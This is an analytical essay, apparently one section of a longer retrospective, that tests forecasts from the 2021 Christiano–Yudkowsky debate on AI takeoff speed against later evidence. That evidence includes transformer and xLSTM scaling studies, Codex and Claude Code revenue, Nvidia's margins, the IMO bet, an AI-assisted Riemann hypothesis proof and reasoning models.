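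These numbers support Yudkowsky more than any others, and they fit Gwern's account of scaling. They also contradict Christiano's picture of progress as many small improvements, at least for this period, because the transformer accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gains for 2023 on a logarithmic scale. But the 352x figure is extrapolated a long way, from training runs that by a rough count used at most about 2×10¹⁷ operations to the 1.3×10²² assumed for 2023. Changing the gap between the exponents by up to 25%, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, moves the estimate of total progress from 3,360x to anywhere between 485x and 35,860x.

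The comparison could be unfair in either direction. The LSTM had no attention, so some of the gap comes from attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced in 2014. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's results. But the models read only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts. I would put much more trust in the finding that the gain grows than in any particular figure for 2023.

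Gundlach and colleagues' work also weakens Shulman's argument in the debate that past progress was smooth enough to suggest many independent contributions. They describe a series of models that all use the same modern transformer design, with more compute each year. The design's efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A steady curve can therefore come from one old idea and growing compute, and someone who saw only the curve could easily credit it to dozens of new ideas.

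### Recurrent networks that do scale

Christiano had also guessed that better-tuned recurrent networks would keep up with transformers for longer. The nearest thing to a large-scale test is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which compared the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, with transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2. The team trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8×10¹⁸ and 8.5×10²² operations and the same data and training recipe for both designs. The xLSTM had a lower error at every compute budget they compared.

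So recurrent networks as a class don't stop improving at 100 million parameters. Part of the xLSTM's advantage comes from how much computation attention requires. The main experiments used texts of 8,192 tokens, and the xLSTM's computation grows in proportion to length while attention's grows with the square, which leaves compute for a larger model. But some of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops the xLSTM, and Beck and colleagues adapted the shared training recipe from one made for an earlier xLSTM, so the result is less decisive than it looks. A recipe tuned for transformers might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

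The xLSTM supports about half of Christiano's prediction. He expected careful initialisation and normalisation to be enough, but its designers replaced the LSTM's memory cell with one that can process a whole text in parallel during training. They also alternated these cells with the same kind of feedforward layers as a transformer. Gwern had made a similar point in 2021 about other networks without attention that were becoming popular again. He said their designers seemed to have started with a modern transformer and asked how much of it they could remove. The xLSTM makes a recurrent GPT-3 look possible, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have built such a model by 2020, because it came years after GPT-3 and uses ideas from the transformer.

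## GPT-3 and the forecasts that can now be checked

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought GPT-3 fitted his own view. In their September 21 conversation with Cotra, Christiano agreed that the step up from GPT-2 was a lot of progress, but said that "spending 100x more is a lot more money". The design had hardly changed. Christiano mentioned small changes to normalisation, which neither he nor Yudkowsky considered an architectural innovation.

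GPT-3 also earned little at first. Yudkowsky compared it to a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Christiano thought the gaps in GPT-3's coverage mattered less than its being "still really dumb". Discussing Codex, OpenAI's code-writing descendant of GPT-3, he said that whether progress is discontinuous depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after the point where it would be a really big deal. He thought they usually build it somewhat before that point and then improve it gradually.

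Yudkowsky saw many abilities that seemed to start working at the same time. He asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such metric would capture the change in kind that many people felt. Christiano replied by asking for a particular application, which didn't really answer his questions.

Whether progress looks smooth depends heavily on the metric. In OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3, the error in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. But accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from less than 10% in a version with 13 billion parameters to 80% in the full model, which was 13 times larger. A smooth improvement can produce a jump like that. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰. Its success rate is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is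 0.8 and 60% when p is 0.95. So Yudkowsky was right that single abilities can appear abruptly. But tasks of different lengths become possible at different times, so total usefulness over many tasks can still rise gradually, and Christiano's predictions are about that total.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. By this measure GPT-2 scored about two seconds and GPT-3 about nine. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, predicts almost exactly that gain for the 15 months between the two models. Yudkowsky had already objected to this kind of argument, because he expected people to fit curves to events afterwards and then declare the events on trend. "Trend lines permit anything," he said. Forecasts made in advance are a better test,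 and both Christiano and Yudkowsky made some.

### Codex and Nvidia

Christiano's most specific commercial forecast was about Codex's revenue. In a September 14 exchange with Yudkowsky, he suggested that it would quickly reach a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky thought he might accept a bet on "literally anything else but that". He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. They never agreed on terms, partly because competition could keep earnings far below the product's value.

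GitHub Copilot, the first big product built on Codex, went on general sale in June 2022. Four annual doublings from that year give at most $160 million in 2026.

| Year | Forecast, at most | Yearly revenue rate of one actual product |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $20 million | About $120 million (GitHub Copilot, a million subscribers at $10 a month) |
| 2025 | $80 million | $1 billion (Anthropic's Claude Code, in November) |
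| 2026 | $160 million | $2.5 billion (Claude Code, in February) |

Even counting Claude Code's revenue alone, the forecast was about 16 times too low for 2026. From the first row of the table to the last, revenue grew nearly fourfold a year. Claude Code reached its first billion six months after general release, which looks like the jumpier income that Yudkowsky suggested should count in his favor. But worse tools had already been earning real money for three years, as Christiano's argument requires. Christiano had also said that low overall AI growth would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, so although his number was badly wrong, it was wrong in the direction that fits his broader view.

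His forecast about Nvidia was more clearly wrong. He expected the company's markup on AI chips to erode, buyers eventually to move away from its processors, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was happy to use the chipmaker TSMC for comparison. He had already lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor holdings rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%, but he said he liked the bet even more for the coming year.

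Nvidia's gross margin then rose from about 65% in the financial year ending January 2022 to 75% three years later, which means its prices went from about 2.9 times its direct costs to four times. By the end of 2025, its shares were worth roughly eight times as much as in September 2021, and TSMC's about two and a half times as much. Google did become a serious rival supplier, and Christiano set no deadline for the "eventual" move. But a lead he expected competitors to erode grew for years while the stakes rose enormously. This counts against the idea that rivals soon match a leader.

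### The Olympiad bet

The forecast closest to a settled bet is about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms. Christiano gave a less than 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and perhaps 20% that one would win bronze or silver.

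In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. The bet took its conditions from an existing challenge, and people disagreed about the details. According to a clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, most of the confusion came from two deadlines, "end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO". The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

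The event Christiano gave a 4% chance, an AI solving the hardest problem, did not happen. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

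Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, as Christiano had agreed in advance that it would. Christiano had also written that a win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened.

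Christiano warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving. The actual result is stronger evidence, because the winners were general language models writing ordinary prose, built by companies at the centre of the AI industry. The result surprised him, but two rivals reached the same score in the same week, which is what he expects in a crowded field.

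### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. In September 2021, Yudkowsky brought it up as something an AI might prove without much effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one-third chance that a proof would be automated before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year.

Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians verified it the next day. World growth was far below 7%; the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecast for 2026 was 3.1%.

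The proof may not count as "automated." According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge could say that the forecast is still open. If the proof does count, an event that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance has happened.

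How much this should change anyone's view depends on what probability Yudkowsky would have given. Christiano guessed that it was above 90%, and 0.9 divided by one third gives a likelihood ratio of 2.7 to 1 against Christiano. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he was confident that there would be no such growth before the end of the world, but much less confident that anyone would prove the hypothesis by then. He put the chance of a proof at about 65% if there was a relatively long time left and 40% if there were only about five years, because people might not get around to it. Those numbers give ratios of about 2 and 1.2. The two men were also estimating slightly different things, since Yudkowsky gave the chance of a proof before the world ends and Christiano the chance of a proof before rapid growth.

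They did not agree on a bet. The next day Christiano said a proof would be "not that surprising", because he didn't know where formal mathematics belonged among the useful things AI could do, and the obvious approach seemed to be working. Yudkowsky worried that the problem might be an unfairly easy target for existing methods. This ratio and the two-to-one ratio from the Olympiad are not independent, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Both forecasts went wrong largely because AI got good at mathematics faster than Christiano expected.

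There was a precursor, as Christiano would predict, but it came only three months before. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the hypothesis itself.

The speed fits one of the few general forecasts Yudkowsky was willing to make. He predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano expected this to take years rather than decades. AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and the Riemann proof came 28 months later. Chess programs took decades to go from strong amateur to world champion. Both men were right about mathematics, though the result supports Yudkowsky's forecast more strongly.

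### Did reasoning models break the pattern?

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. It was the first widely used reasoning model, a language model trained by trial and error to reason at length in writing before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

The gain can be roughly estimated by comparing o1 with GPT-4.5, an ordinary model that OpenAI released in early 2025 and trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems. If the old method still scored that far below o1 with ten times the compute, the new method was worth well over a 10x increase in compute on this test, far above Christiano's 4x threshold. The comparison slightly overstates o1's advantage, because a reasoning model also uses much more computation each time it answers. The gain was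 smaller outside mathematics, science and code, and GPT-4.5 was better than o1 at recalling facts.

His view in 2021 was sometimes less strict. On September 21 he suggested that any important task might see one innovation that helped as much as making the model ten times larger, as long as such innovations made up a minority of the progress. Reasoning could be that innovation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek quickly matched o1 with R1, which it released on January 20, 2025, about four months after the o1 preview and less than seven weeks after the full version. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for the full o1, and DeepSeek published the method and the model.

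Both men also thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and expected its successors to improve on this. Christiano thought larger models would be enough, perhaps with a different training objective, while Yudkowsky expected a big architectural innovation. Christiano did better here, because reasoning training is a new objective for a network that can still be an ordinary transformer, as R1 was. But Yudkowsky can claim some credit for an answer he gave that same evening, when Christiano listed some possible innovations for him to rate as large or small. Yudkowsky said that "internal stochastic actions trained with reinforce" sounded large. REINFORCE is a simple algorithm for learning by trial and error, and reasoning training is close to that description because it samples lines of reasoning and rewards the ones that reach correct answers.

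### Bends in the trend

The measures of overall progress start to rise faster at about this time, but they don't jump. METR found that the task length it measures had doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but about every four months in the last part of that period. Those rates correspond to 3.3-fold and eightfold growth per year. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in December 2025 that the best score on the index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

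Cotra had suggested betting on how many of a set of benchmark trends would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break, and the bends support his doubt. Several years of progress never arrived at once on these measures, so there was no discontinuity. But a forecast that extrapolated the old slope would have been further off each month, probably in large part because of a single idea.

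Christiano also underestimated how quickly methods would improve. He noted that the compute needed for one image-recognition task had been halving in a little over a year, and predicted that it would tend to fall more slowly for other tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an idea that improves efficiency fourfold provides only about nine months of progress, and a tenfold improvement about 15 months, so neither would be close to a discontinuity.

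Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, went further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. At roughly $2 an hour for a chip that does 1.4×10¹⁸ useful operations in that time, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said the world would start to look more like Christiano's if investment in one model reached $50 billion. Individual training runs cost far less than that, though some companies plan to spend far more on data centres.

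These figures undermine the idea that progress since GPT-3 has come mostly from spending more on the same design. But they can't show whether the gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones, and Christiano's argument depends on most of the gain coming from small ones. Sixteen improvements of 1.12x each multiply to about 6x, the same as a single 6x improvement. Over three years, a sixfold yearly gain compounds to 216x, which could come from many small changes or from one 100x idea and small changes worth about 2x.

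### How close the leading companies are

The leading companies were close together in late 2026, at least in public. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Google's model first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), it ranked Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places and Google's newest model third.

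There is a similar case in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution about two months later. All this supports Christiano's expectation that no group gets far ahead for long. But the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and a ranking of public models doesn't measure the gap between those.

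### If powerful AI comes within ten years

Christiano expected a faster takeoff if powerful AI arrived soon. In November 2021 a reader of the debate argued that slow takeoff is hard to reconcile with powerful AI arriving in less than ten years, because the industry would have no time to mature and the economy no time to double over four years. Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that takeoff would then be "very fast", with a median of perhaps a year and very likely at least two months, and that there would be no time for "big broad impacts" first. He still expected a significantly more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky did. He had told Yudkowsky in September that if AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's.

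In 2021 Christiano thought this was unlikely, since he doubted that the arguments justified even a 20% chance of such AI within ten years. In an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

The ten years end in November 2031. If world output started its first one-year doubling then, it would need to have grown by an average of 19% a year since November 2027 to meet his test for a slow takeoff.
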